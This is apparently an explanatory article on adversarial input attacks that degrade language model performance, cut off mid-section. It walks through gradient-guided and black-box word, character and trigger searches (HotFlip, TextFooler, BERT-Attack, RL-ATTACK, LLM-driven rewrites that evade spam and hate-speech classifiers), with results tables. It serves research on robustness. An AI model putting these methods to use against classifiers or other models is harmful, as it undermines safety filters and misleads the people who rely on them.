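# Input attacks that broadly degrade language model performance

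## What an input attack is and what counts as broad degradation

An input attack changes the text given to a trained language model in order to worsen its output. The attacker does not alter the model's weights (the numbers set during training) or its training data. The change, called a perturbation, may be a single swapped letter, a replaced word or several added paragraphs, and it may cause the model to answer wrongly, late or not at all. An attack causes broad degradation when it harms performance across many inputs, tasks or models, or harms several qualities of the output, rather than affecting one chosen target.

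Such attacks are older than large language models. Two groups of researchers demonstrated them against spam filters in 2004, and two other groups used gradients (explained below) to find them for neural networks in 2013, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) taxonomy of attacks. Language models have the same weakness, but the way they process text complicates it.

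### From text to answer

A large language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. In an example from the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 44% to "all", 33% to "the", 15% to "your" and 8% to "that".

A language model reads text as tokens, which are strings of characters from a fixed vocabulary. A common way to build that vocabulary is byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters (in practice, single bytes) and repeatedly merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large body of text. The textbook chapter *Words and Tokens* runs the algorithm on the toy corpus "set new new renew reset renew", where it joins "n" and "e" first, then "ne" and "w". After tens of thousands of merges, the vocabulary has 50,000 to 200,000 entries.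 Most English words are then single tokens, while rare or unseen words split into several. In the lecture notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705*, the drawn-out spelling "beeaaaach" is split, while the long but ordinary word "undoubtedly" stays whole. A one-letter misspelling of "undoubtedly" would probably be split too, so a change that a human reader barely notices can replace one familiar token with several odd ones.

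For each token the model looks up an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. At the scale of Llama 3 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 numbers, according to the course text *Tokenizers*. Many layers of arithmetic turn the embeddings of the whole input into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores u into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

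p(w) = exp(u_w) / Σ_v exp(u_v)

If the vocabulary had only four words, scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 would give the four percentages above. To write a longer text, the system picks a token, appends it to the input and repeats the calculation.

Almost any task can be framed as next-token prediction. Jurafsky and Martin suggest classifying a film review by asking for its sentiment and comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. A model answers a factual question by continuing the text after the question. A perturbation anywhere in the prompt can affect the answer because each token's probability depends on all the text before it, including text unrelated to the question.

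Loss is a number for how badly a prediction missed. Language models normally use the cross-entropy loss, which comes down to minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct token:

L = −log p(y)

If "all" is correct, the loss in the example is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If "all" had received only 8%, the loss would have been 2.53.

The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss would change if each number in the calculation rose slightly. Training computes the gradient with respect to the weights and adjusts them to lower the loss. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the input embeddings, and use it to look for a change to the text that raises the loss.

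### The attacker's problem

Write x for the original text, y for the correct answer, f for the model and B(x) for the set of altered texts that the attacker allows. The problem is then

choose x′ in B(x) to maximize L(f(x′), y)

The set B(x) might contain every text that differs from x by at most three swapped letters, or every text made by adding one sentence to the end of x. The changes should be meaning-preserving, which means that they leave the correct answer unchanged and remove nothing needed to find it. Researchers dispute how often published attacks meet this condition. Without it the problem is trivial, because anyone can get a different answer by asking a different question.

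*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a software library for running such attacks, divides an attack into four parts. A transformation generates candidate changes, such as swapping a word for a near-synonym. Constraints reject candidates that alter the text too much. A search method selects which candidates to try, and a goal function checks whether the output counts as a success. In the paper's opening example, the attack program TextFooler changes "Perfect performance by the actor" to "Spotless performance by the actor", and the prediction of a sentiment classifier built on BERT, an older language model, changes from 99% positive to 100% negative.

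That attack is untargeted because any wrong label would have counted as a success. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong output, which is harder when there are many possible outputs. Of the 16 published attacks that Morris and colleagues reimplemented, 13 aim at untargeted misclassification, and one of these also has a targeted version. The other three include an attack on translation that tries to lower the quality score as far as possible.

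Maximizing the loss is only a means to such a goal. Suppose a classifier chooses between two labels and gives the correct one a probability of 90%. If an attack reduces this to 55%, the loss rises about sixfold, but the classifier still chooses the correct label.

The search is easier with images than with text. A pixel's brightness is a number that an attacker can change slightly, so the attacker can use the gradient directly to alter the picture, and thousands of these changes together can be invisible. *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a page in the TextAttack library's documentation, gives the example of a photograph of a pig that a classifier labels an airliner after an attacker adds a little well-chosen noise. Text can't be changed this gradually, because there is no token partway between "perfect" and "spotless", and a reader can always in principle see that two texts differ.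 Attackers therefore settle for altered text that looks nearly the same, as with typos, or that means nearly the same, as with synonyms.

There are also too many possible changes to try them all. For a text of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are more than 10^17 ways to replace exactly three tokens. The gradient is only a rough guide to which replacements will work. If e is the embedding of the current token, e′ that of a candidate replacement and g the gradient at that position, the estimated change in loss is g · (e′ − e). This estimate is reliable only when the embedding changes very little, and replacing a token changes it much more than that.

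*How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a version of HotFlip, an attack method from 2017. This version picks positions in the text at random. At each position, it uses the gradient to shortlist the 50 tokens with the largest estimated increase in loss, runs the model with each one to measure the actual increase, and keeps the best one only if the loss rises. As a control, the paper puts random tokens in the same positions. The gradient-guided replacements changed the output more than the random ones in all six models tested, four sizes of GPT-2 and two of Qwen2.5. These models are small, and GPT-2 dates from 2019, so the experiment is poor evidence of how much damage a current system would suffer. But the control separates the effect of choosing tokens well from the effect of merely corrupting some share of the text, and many attack studies lack one.

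### Who can alter the text, and with what access

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, can do and knows. For input attacks on language models, Vassilev and colleagues distinguish two capabilities. An attacker with query access submits text to the model directly, as an ordinary user does. An attacker with resource control changes something that the model will take in later. Anyone who writes a web page that a search assistant retrieves has this second capability, as does anyone who sends a file to an office that uses a model to summarize its mail automatically.

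The two positions differ in who is harmed. Users who garble their own questions mostly get worse answers. They harm others when the model evaluates the text for someone else, as a spam filter does, or when an input takes so much computation that it ties up a shared service. With a poisoned web page, the victim is usually the person who asked the question. The page's author does not know what that question will be, so cannot tune the perturbation to it. The perturbation has to work with many different questions, which makes breadth a practical requirement for some attackers.

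White-box attackers can read the model's weights and so compute gradients, while black-box attackers see only its outputs. NIST defines white-box more strictly, to include knowledge of the training data, and calls the cases in between "gray-box". Some black-box services return token probabilities along with the text, so an attacker can see whether a change moved the model toward the desired output even when the answer stayed the same. Others return only the answer, which gives the attacker much less information to guide the search. Every query also costs money and may attract notice, so studies usually report how many an attack needed.

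An attacker who lacks a closed model's weights can build the perturbation on an open model, with full white-box access, and then try it on the closed one. If it works there too, the attack transfers. Vassilev and colleagues note that transfer makes freely downloadable models useful for attacking commercial systems, although the demonstrations they cite for language models concern forbidden content rather than lost accuracy.

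Input attacks differ from three related kinds of attack. Data poisoning corrupts a model's training data, so the damage is in the weights before anyone uses the model. A jailbreak is an input that gets around restrictions on what the model may produce, and the attacker wants a capable answer to a forbidden request. Prompt injection places instructions in the input that override those of the user or developer, typically to make the system do something for the attacker. The distinction is least clear for prompt injection, because NIST includes in that category some inputs whose only effect is to stall the model or make it return an empty reply, and these also fit the definition of an input attack.

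### Four senses of "broad"

In its most familiar sense, broad degradation means that the same perturbation harms the answers to many different questions. Vassilev and colleagues call such an attack universal. An attack method has a weaker kind of breadth if it succeeds on many inputs but needs a different perturbation for each. TextFooler, for example, can make a model misclassify a large share of the reviews in a test set, but it searches for new substitutions for each review.

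Breadth across tasks means that the harm carries over from one task to others, such as from sentiment classification to arithmetic or translation. Here too, an attack method can apply more widely than the inputs it produces. Morris and colleagues explain that a researcher could apply TextFooler's search to a translation model by writing a new goal function, but the search would have to run again on the new task.

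An attack that transfers is broad across models. A kind of perturbation can also be broad in this sense without any search, if most models happen to handle it badly. *Brittlebench* (2026) tested altered prompts on open-weight models and commercial frontier models, and found that the commercial ones had higher average scores but lost about as many points. The loss depended strongly on which part of the prompt was changed. Paraphrases written by a language model did comparatively little harm and sometimes raised the scores of open-weight models.

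An attacker may also want to degrade only one model. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) describes a search for altered versions of questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, that make one chosen model fail while reference models still answer correctly. The models were Qwen2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, all open and of similar size. Such an attack could cover hundreds of questions on dozens of subjects while targeting a single model, which could help someone push a competitor down a leaderboard.

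The remaining sense concerns the qualities of the output: accuracy, confidence, coherence and speed. An attack can damage one of these without affecting the others. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) studies attacks on confidence alone. In one case, an attack on an image classifier that was right on 88% of the images left its answers unchanged but raised the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy from about 3 percentage points to 64. A test that counted only right and wrong answers would have shown no damage. Similarly, an input that makes a model do a long, pointless calculation may delay its answer without making it wrong.

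Chan and colleagues found a milder version of the same effect in GPT-2. They measured how much the generated text changed, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model's average loss, which they treat as a sign of its predictive confidence. Randomly replacing 30% of the tokens changed the generated text about as much as randomly replacing 30% of the words (0.58 and 0.57), but the loss rose from 3.9 on clean text to 8.6 in one case and only 7.4 in the other. When they increased the share of randomly changed characters from 30% to 50%, the change in the generated text rose from 0.88 to 0.93 while the loss fell from 7.2 to 6.7, so the heavier corruption would look milder if judged by loss alone.

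A report that an attack "broadly degrades" a model is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which of the four senses of "broadly" applies. Breadth in one sense is weak evidence of breadth in another, and few experiments test all four.

### The basic scores

Most studies of accuracy use three numbers. Suppose a test has 100 items and the model answers 80 correctly when nobody interferes. Its clean accuracy is 80%. An attack then breaks 20 of those 80 answers, and by chance repairs none of the 20 that were already wrong. The model still answers 60 items correctly, so its accuracy under attack is 60%. The attack success rate counts only the items that the model got right to begin with, and is 20 out of 80, or 25%. (The performance drop rate, common in benchmark surveys, divides the fall in score by the clean score and here gives 25% as well.)

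TextAttack's documentation reports a run of DeepWordBug, an attack that edits characters, against a small neural network of an older type that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Before the attack, the classifier got 157 of 200 reviews right, a clean accuracy of 78.5%. The attack made it misclassify 128 of those 157, a success rate of 81.5%. That left 29 correct answers out of 200, an accuracy under attack of 14.5%. The program did not attack the 43 reviews that the classifier had already misjudged, so the attack could not turn any wrong answers into right ones.

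An attack that adds the same string to every item can also turn wrong answers into right ones. If the attack in the 100-item example had also corrected five wrong answers, the score on the altered test would be 65%, but the attack success rate would still be 25%. Two studies can therefore report different numbers for the same damage.

The attack success rate can also mislead in comparisons between models. An attack might cause a model with 95% clean accuracy to lose half of its correct answers, and a model with 60% clean accuracy to lose a quarter. The attack success rate is twice as high against the first model, but that model is still slightly more accurate under attack, at 47.5% versus 45%. Reporting clean accuracy alongside either of the other scores removes the ambiguity.

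Chatbots usually choose their tokens partly at random, so some answers change between runs even without an attack. A test that runs the clean items only once will count some of that noise as damage. When a program searches for an attack on each item separately, it scores a success if any one of its attempts works. DeepWordBug needed about 33 queries per successful attack on the film reviews. The 14.5% accuracy was measured after the program had tried many edits on every review, and a single random typo would reduce accuracy far less.

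## Attack experiments that replace characters and words

Most attack programs build a new perturbation for each input. This takes more computation than reusing one universal string, but it can exploit the model's weaknesses on that particular text. The programs differ in how they choose the words to change and where they get the replacements.

### Estimating the damage from the gradient

A white-box attacker can compare every possible replacement at a position without trying any of them. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, derived the estimate that makes this possible. It starts from a one-hot vector x, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in the place of the current token and 0 everywhere else. If e_k is the embedding of token k, the embedding at this position is

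e = Σ_k x_k e_k

Replacing token a with token b lowers x_a from 1 to 0 and raises x_b from 0 to 1. If the loss L were a straight-line function of x, it would change by exactly

∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a

By the chain rule, ∂L/∂x_k equals e_k · ∇L, where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding e. Substituting this gives the estimate from the previous section, with a and b for the old and new tokens:

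change in loss ≈ (e_b − e_a) · ∇L

Suppose each embedding has two numbers, the current token's embedding is (0.2, 0.5), and the gradient of the loss is (1.0, −0.5). A candidate at (0.6, 0.1) differs from the current token by (0.4, −0.4), so the estimated change in loss is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. A candidate at (0.1, 0.9) scores −0.3, so it would probably help the model.

In a text of 600 characters with an alphabet of 70, there are 41,400 ways to change one character, and measuring the loss for each would take a separate run of the model. HotFlip's gradient estimate ranks them all after one forward and one backward pass. To combine several edits, HotFlip uses a beam search, which keeps the most promising partly altered texts (ten in the experiments), computes a new gradient for each, and adds one more edit.

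Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a classifier that read news articles character by character and sorted them into four topics. In an article about the South African township of Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the prediction from World, with 57% confidence, to Sci/Tech, with 95% confidence. Most articles needed more than one edit, and the attack changed about 4% of the characters on average. It fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the articles, even when success required the classifier to have 90% confidence in the wrong topic. One edit often greatly changed the classifier's internal representation of a word. After "local" became "loral", the words with the most similar representations were "moral" and "coral".

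The attack did much less damage to a classifier that read whole words. Replacing "good" with "bad" would change the correct answer, so Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a replacement only if it had the same part of speech as the original word and their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. With one or two replacements per sentence, the attack succeeded on 41 film-review sentences, or 2% of those the classifier had got right.

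### Searching without the weights

A black-box attacker can find out which words matter by deleting them. TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, needs only the confidence that the model reports for each label. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the full text, then again with each word deleted in turn. A word's importance is the resulting fall in confidence in the correct label y, or p(y | x) − p(y | x without w). If the deletion changes the predicted label, add the rise in confidence in the new one.
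2. Sort the words by importance and drop function words such as "the" and "when".
3. For the most important word, collect up to 50 near-synonyms, using word embeddings that other researchers had adjusted for this purpose.
4. Reject candidates with a different part of speech. Also reject those that change the sentence too much, as measured by a separate model that turns sentences into vectors.
5. Run the target model with each remaining candidate. If any of them change the label, choose the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original, and stop. Otherwise keep the candidate that lowers confidence the most and go on to the next word.

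Take the five-word review "A warm and funny film". All the confidence values below are invented.

| Text given to the classifier | Confidence in "positive" |
|---|---|
| A warm and funny film | 96% |
| A warm and film | 71% |
| A and funny film | 88% |
| A warm and funny | 95% |
| A warm and amusing film | 83% |
| A warm and humorous film | 90% |
| A warm and comical film | 58% |
| A tender and comical film | 62% |
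| A cordial and comical film | 47% |
| A toasty and comical film | 38% |

Deleting "funny" lowers the classifier's confidence by 25 percentage points, deleting "warm" lowers it by 8 and deleting "film" lowers it by 1, so the search begins with "funny". The filters reject "comedy", which is a noun, and "odd", which has a different meaning here. Of the three remaining candidates, "comical" lowers the confidence most, but the classifier still labels the review positive. The search keeps "comical" and moves on to "warm", where two candidates change the label. TextFooler picks "cordial" if it keeps the sentence closer to the original than "toasty" does, even though "toasty" lowers the confidence further. The search takes 12 queries, including the deletions of "A" and "and", which the table omits.

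Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler on 1,000 texts from each of several datasets. The accuracy of BERT classifiers fell from 86.0% to 11.5% on single sentences from film reviews, from 90.9% to 13.6% on full-length reviews, and from 94.2% to 12.5% on news topics. TextFooler changed 17%, 6% and 22% of the words in these texts, respectively. Longer texts required more queries, an average of 166 for the single sentences and 1,134 for the full reviews.

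As a control, Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but chose them at random instead of by importance. BERT's accuracy was then 68.3% on the film-review sentences and 80.8% on the news, so most of the damage came from targeting the important words.

An attack's success rate also depends partly on how much change the researchers accept as small. HotFlip's word-level attack and one TextFooler experiment both targeted small convolutional networks of the same design, using sentences from film reviews. HotFlip succeeded on 2% of the sentences. TextFooler reduced accuracy from 78.0% to 2.8%, but it changed about three words in a 20-word sentence and accepted looser synonyms.

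Some of TextFooler's changes were clearly not small. Jin and colleagues list cases where it changed "shows the ransom money" to "testify the ransom money", and "kid" to "girl" in a task where the correct answer depends on the difference. Researchers who later re-examined TextFooler's output with human judges disputed how often it keeps the original meaning.

### Synonyms, predicted words and misspellings

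TextFooler looks up synonyms for each word without regard to the sentence around it. BERT-Attack (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gets its candidate replacements from a masked language model, which has learned to fill in hidden words from their context. The attacker uses one copy of BERT to propose words to fool another copy trained as a classifier.

Li and colleagues hide each word to measure its importance, but they leave the sentence intact when they generate replacements with a masked language model. In their example, "I like the cat", if the attacker hides "cat", the model may well suggest "dog", which is just as fluent but changes the meaning. If "cat" stays visible, the suggestions tend to stay closer to it. Leaving the sentence intact also lets a single run of the model produce candidates for every position. But the model doesn't separate synonyms from antonyms. For "A warm and funny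 film", it might suggest "sad" along with "witty", so the program uses a dictionary to remove antonyms when it attacks sentiment classifiers.

In one successful attack, "I highly recommend it" became "I inordinately recommend it" at the end of a favorable film review, and the classifier's verdict changed to negative. Li and colleagues compared the two methods on BERT classifiers:

| Task | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, TextFooler | Accuracy under attack, BERT-Attack | Words changed, TextFooler / BERT-Attack | Queries, TextFooler / BERT-Attack |
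|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 90.9% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 6.1% / 4.4% | 1,134 / 454 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 95.6% | 6.6% | 5.1% | 12.8% / 4.1% | 743 / 273 |
| News topics (AG's News) | 94.2% | 12.5% | 10.6% | 22.0% / 15.4% | 357 / 213 |
| Language inference (SNLI) | 89.4% | 4.0% | 7.4% | 18.5% / 12.4% | 60 / 16 |

In language inference, the model classifies whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. These figures are for attacks on the second sentence, which averages only eight words and gives a masked language model little context. BERT-Attack did less damage than TextFooler on this task. On other tasks, it lowered accuracy by only one or two points more than TextFooler, and its larger advantage was that it needed fewer edits and queries.

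Li and colleagues also varied the order in which the program attacked the words. On MNLI, a second inference dataset, accuracy fell to 7.9% when the program started with the most important words, 20.2% when it chose words at random and 27.2% when it started with the least important. Choosing words at random lowered accuracy far more here than in Jin and colleagues' control, probably in part because the program could make up for a poor choice by changing more words. It changed 12.2% of the words when it chose them at random and 8.8% when it started with the most important.

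*DeepWordBug* misspells words instead of replacing them. In *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) tried several ways to rank words by their effect on the prediction. One measures how much the model's confidence falls when an "unknown" marker replaces a word. Another gives the model only the end of the text and compares its predictions with and without the word. The program then swaps two letters in each high-ranking word, or substitutes, deletes or inserts one. "Funny" might become "fnuny", "fuzny", "funy" or "funrny". The original program works down the ranking until it reaches its limit on edits, without checking whether any edit has worked.

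With a budget of 30, the best ranking method removed an average of 68% of the accuracy of a word-level network across eight datasets, while misspelling random words removed 7%. This budget was large for some of the texts, since the news items average 41 words. The kind of misspelling made little difference because the network had a fixed dictionary and gave every word outside it the same "unknown" embedding. "Fnuny" and "funy" were therefore the same input to the network, and each edit in effect erased a word.

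Current language models split an unfamiliar word into smaller tokens instead of discarding it, so misspellings must degrade performance by some means other than removing words from the input.

Later work has mostly changed where the candidate replacements come from. In *Subtle Shifts, Significant Threats*, Moreno-Muñoz, Ureña-López and Martínez-Cámara (2025) asked six small generative models for a synonym that fits the sentence. Llama-3.2-1B, one of the two smallest, scored highest on a measure that combines success rate with the share of words left unchanged, but its output was less similar than average to the original text. Qwen2.5-7B preserved meaning best but scored lowest on the combined measure. The higher-scoring attacks may owe some of their success to changes in meaning.

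*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares swap attacks on search systems, generative models and the reward models that score answers during training. Swaps guided purely by gradients tended to produce nonsense, while swaps from a masked language model were much more readable and still succeeded.

### Learning which replacements work

TextFooler and BERT-Attack use the same candidates against every target. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-ATTACK*, trained the source of the candidates on the target's own reactions. Their attacker is also a copy of BERT that proposes words for each position. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and shifts toward those that earn a higher reward. The general form of the reward is

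r = α [C(y | x) − C(y | x′)] + (1 − α) S(x, x′)

where C is the target's confidence in the correct label y, x′ is the altered text and S is the similarity between the two texts. If the confidence falls from 92% to 40%, the term in square brackets is 0.52.

In training, the attacker replaces tokens at random positions and the target classifies the result. An update then makes each replacement more likely in proportion to the reward, or less likely if the target's confidence rose. Chen and colleagues adjusted only about 0.6 million of the attacker's 109.5 million parameters. The attack itself follows the older procedure. It ranks the tokens by importance, takes the top three, tries up to 40 learned replacements for each and keeps those that lower the target's confidence the most.

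Li and colleagues tested RL-ATTACK on BERT classifiers for language inference, whose accuracy on unaltered text was between 82% and 89%. The attack reduced accuracy to 2.03% on SNLI and to 0.90% and 0.80% on the two versions of MNLI, using an average of 13 to 16 queries per text. In the same comparison, TextFooler reduced accuracy to between 4.0% and 9.6% and used 60 to 86 queries.

Training contributed only a small part of this, since the same attacker without training reduced accuracy to 5.73%, 3.00% and 2.10%. The query counts exclude training, during which the attacker observed the target's confidence on many examples. This is easy when the attacker has a private copy of the classifier, but it would be expensive against a paid service.

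Chen and colleagues set α to 1 in the reported experiments, which removes similarity from the reward. The altered texts still scored as more similar to the originals than TextFooler's did, probably because RL-ATTACK changed fewer tokens. However, the method does not require replacements to be synonyms or even words. In the paper's example, the letter "g" replaces the period after "people", and the classifier's answer changes from "entailment" at 92% to "neutral" at 58%. A reader would ignore "peopleg" as a typo, so the attack exposes a weakness in the classifier. But the classifier is BERT, a 2018 model with a small fraction of the parameters of current systems, so the example is weak evidence of how a large generative model would handle the same edit.

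### Attacks that a language model writes

An attack can use a large language model to rewrite the whole text instead of replacing one word at a time. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) built two such attacks against GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, which acted as classifiers for spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. The attacker sees only the label the target returns.

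In the first attack, Dynamic Deceptor, one model explains why the target probably gave its label. A second model turns the explanation into instructions, and a third follows them to rewrite the text. A fourth scores how similar the result is to the original. If the target still answers correctly or the similarity is too low, the process repeats, up to eight times. The second attack, Static Deceptor, skips the explanation and gives the rewriting model the same instructions each time. With GPT-4o, Dynamic Deceptor costs about 7 cents per text and Static Deceptor about 1.5 cents.

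For comparison, Sultana and colleagues ran PromptAttack, an earlier method in which a language model works without feedback to add typos, swap in synonyms or paraphrase the text. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Task | Target | Dynamic Deceptor | Static Deceptor | PromptAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | GPT-4o | 51.5% | 25.3% | 1.0% |
| | Llama-3-70B | 63.5% | 74.0% | 0% |
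| Spam, second dataset | GPT-4o | 47.4% | 44.1% | 0% |
| | Llama-3-70B | 61.3% | 75.4% | 0% |
| Hate speech | GPT-4o | 96.8% | 92.0% | 0% |
| | Llama-3-70B | 98.9% | 89.7% | 1.1% |
| Toxic comments | GPT-4o | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0% |
| | Llama-3-70B | 86.0% | 60.0% | 0% |
| Fake news | GPT-4o | 65.5% | 63.1% | 1.2% |
| | Llama-3-70B | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The reported success rates suggest that these models withstand unguided edits but fail badly when the attacker can react to their answers. The rates also count some correct answers as failures, because a classifier is right to call a comment harmless if the rewrite has removed its toxicity. The paper does not estimate how many. When Sultana and colleagues inspected the rewritten texts by hand, the hate speech and toxic comments seemed less aggressive than the originals. Spam messages had often lost their links and phone numbers, and some fake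 news had gained fictional scenarios. Static Deceptor's rewrites for Llama-3-70B often kept only fragments of the original, yet the similarity checker, also Llama-3-70B, gave them high scores.

The same doubt applies to the transfer results. Sultana and colleagues tested the successful rewrites from Dynamic Deceptor on other classifiers, including a BERT-based detector of toxic comments. Between 68% and 100% of the rewrites fooled these classifiers too. Real adversarial examples can transfer this well, but texts that were no longer spam or hate speech would produce the same result. In a separate test, GPT-4o wrote attacks on Llama-3-70B and succeeded on 48% to 93% of the texts, depending on the task. The attacker could still see Llama's labels during the search, so this test shows that the attack can work when the attacking and target models differ, but it doesn't measure transfer.

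All the texts in these experiments also came from one class, such as spam that the attacker wanted to pass as legitimate. Results for the other class can be very different. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) had the language models Llama 3.3, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 rewrite truthful and deceptive statements to mislead a deception classifier. Rewrites by Llama 3.3, the most effective of the three, lowered the classifier's confidence in the original label by an average of 60 points for deceptive statements but only 10 for truthful ones. Similarly, TextFooler could easily make a classifier take real news for fake but had much more trouble making it take fake news for real.

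### How far the results carry over to large generative models

The older attacks need to see the model's confidence in each label, which many chatbots don't report. They are also slow on large models. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *TF-Attack*, ran BERT-Attack on LLaMA, an early open model from Meta, and found that an attack took about 30 times as long as ordinary use of the model. The importance scores were also less informative, because they were almost the same for every word in a sentence, whereas on BERT a few words stood out clearly.

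BERT-Attack had a success rate of 86% on IMDB film reviews when it was run directly against LLaMA. The altered reviews it had built for BERT, a smaller model, fooled LLaMA only 9% of the time and ChatGPT 13% of the time.

A different attack made the same family of models look far more robust. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*, used the gradient to choose synonyms, with a score close to HotFlip's (e_b − e_a) · ∇L. On three tasks with two possible labels, including the IMDB reviews, the attack succeeded against 11% to 16% of the texts that fine-tuned Llama models had classified correctly. Against T5, an older model from Google, it succeeded on 64% to 96%. White-box access should have made the attack on Llama stronger, but its success rate on IMDB was about 13%, compared with BERT-Attack's 86%. The models and training were not identical,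 but a gap this wide suggests that the low success rate is due as much to the attack's weakness as to the model's robustness. Studies also define the success rate differently. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) divides by all the test items, including those that the model got wrong before the attack, which lowers the rate.

More recent experiments test knowledge and reasoning instead of sentiment. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* ran word and character attacks on 285 MMLU questions. Its three small open models ran locally, so the attacks could use the probabilities of the four answer letters. Without the rule that protected the reference models, the attacks moderately lowered every model's accuracy. DeepWordBug did less damage than BAE, which, like BERT-Attack, gets its replacements from a masked language model. The paper attributes this difference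 to modern models' ability to cope with typos.

Typos can still do significant damage when they are frequent enough. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered one random character in 10% of the words in each prompt, without searching for the most harmful changes. They either replaced the character with one from a neighboring key or swapped it with the next letter. The scores below are averages over four tests of reading, common sense and mathematics.

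| Model | Clean accuracy | Neighboring keys | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

Letting GPT-5.4 reason at length before answering made it more fragile. Adding fillers such as "um" and "you know" had almost no effect on the open models, so the extra input length did not cause the performance losses. Zhu and colleagues attribute these losses to the tokenizer, which breaks misspelled words into unusual pieces that draw the model's attention away from the useful parts of the prompt.

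The evidence for this explanation is uneven. In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B lost 18 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when 10% of the words had a neighboring-key typo, and 28 points when they had swapped letters. In a smaller controlled experiment with the same model, test and rate of typos, it lost only 5 points with neighboring-key typos and 1 point with swapped letters, although both kinds broke up the tokens equally. Numbers also account for most of the failures on GSM8K. If the typos altered digits, they changed the meaning of some problems and removed information the model needed to solve them.

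*Fragile Thoughts* (2026) cites an earlier result closer to the smaller figures, in which single-character typos reduced Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 43.7% to 38.6%.

PromptAttack had almost no success against GPT-4o, although random typos lowered the same model's score by eight points. Differences between the tasks may explain much of this gap. A spam message usually contains several signs that it is spam, so damaging one leaves the others intact, whereas a mathematics problem may state each number only once. The open models' losses were also smallest on BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about passages that often give the same information in more than one place.

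The older experiments on classifiers are therefore useful for designing a search, but unreliable for predicting how much damage it will do. Searching for the best characters to alter would probably lower GPT-5.4's performance more than random typos do, but none of these experiments tested such a search on that model.

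## Searches for one added string that lowers accuracy on many tasks

TextFooler and similar attacks need a new search for every text. An attacker can instead search once for a short string that lowers accuracy on many texts, then add it to new inputs without querying the model again. Some of these strings are ordinary sentences, such as the irrelevant remarks that CatAttack adds to math problems, but automatic searches usually produce gibberish. Good evidence shows that such strings lower scores, but it is less clear how often they damage a model's abilities in general and how often they only push its answers toward one label.

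### One trigger for a whole dataset

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for what they call a trigger, a string that makes a model give a chosen wrong label to any text in a dataset. If t is the trigger, x a text and ỹ the chosen label, the problem is

choose t to minimize the average of L(f(t + x), ỹ) over the texts x

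where t + x is the text with the trigger in front. To make a film-review classifier call positive reviews negative, the search works as follows:

1. Put a placeholder such as "the the the" in front of every positive review in a batch.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for the label "negative" at each of the three positions, and average it over the batch.
3. Apply HotFlip's gradient estimate with this averaged gradient to rank every word in the vocabulary as a replacement.
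4. Run the model with the 20 best candidates, keep the one with the lowest loss on the batch, and repeat.

The search favors words that work on most reviews, because a word that works on only one barely changes the average. It excluded words that express sentiment and found the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding this trigger to the start of new positive reviews reduced a small neural network's accuracy from 86.2% to 29.1%. A search for a trigger that works on negative reviews found "comedy comedy blutarsky", which reduced accuracy on them from 86.6% to 23.6%.

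Adding a single word before the second sentence lowered accuracy on language inference. Wallace and colleagues searched for such words using the gradients of two models, then tested them on a third. The table gives the third model's accuracy on SNLI.

| Correct label | Clean accuracy | Added word | Accuracy with the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 90.9% | nobody | 0.5% |
| Neutral | 83.0% | nobody | 13.6% |
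| Contradiction | 85.2% | joyously | 60.7% |

Wallace and colleagues trace these failures to regularities in the dataset. They ranked words by pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often a word w appears with a label c than chance would predict:

PMI(w, c) = log [p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c))]

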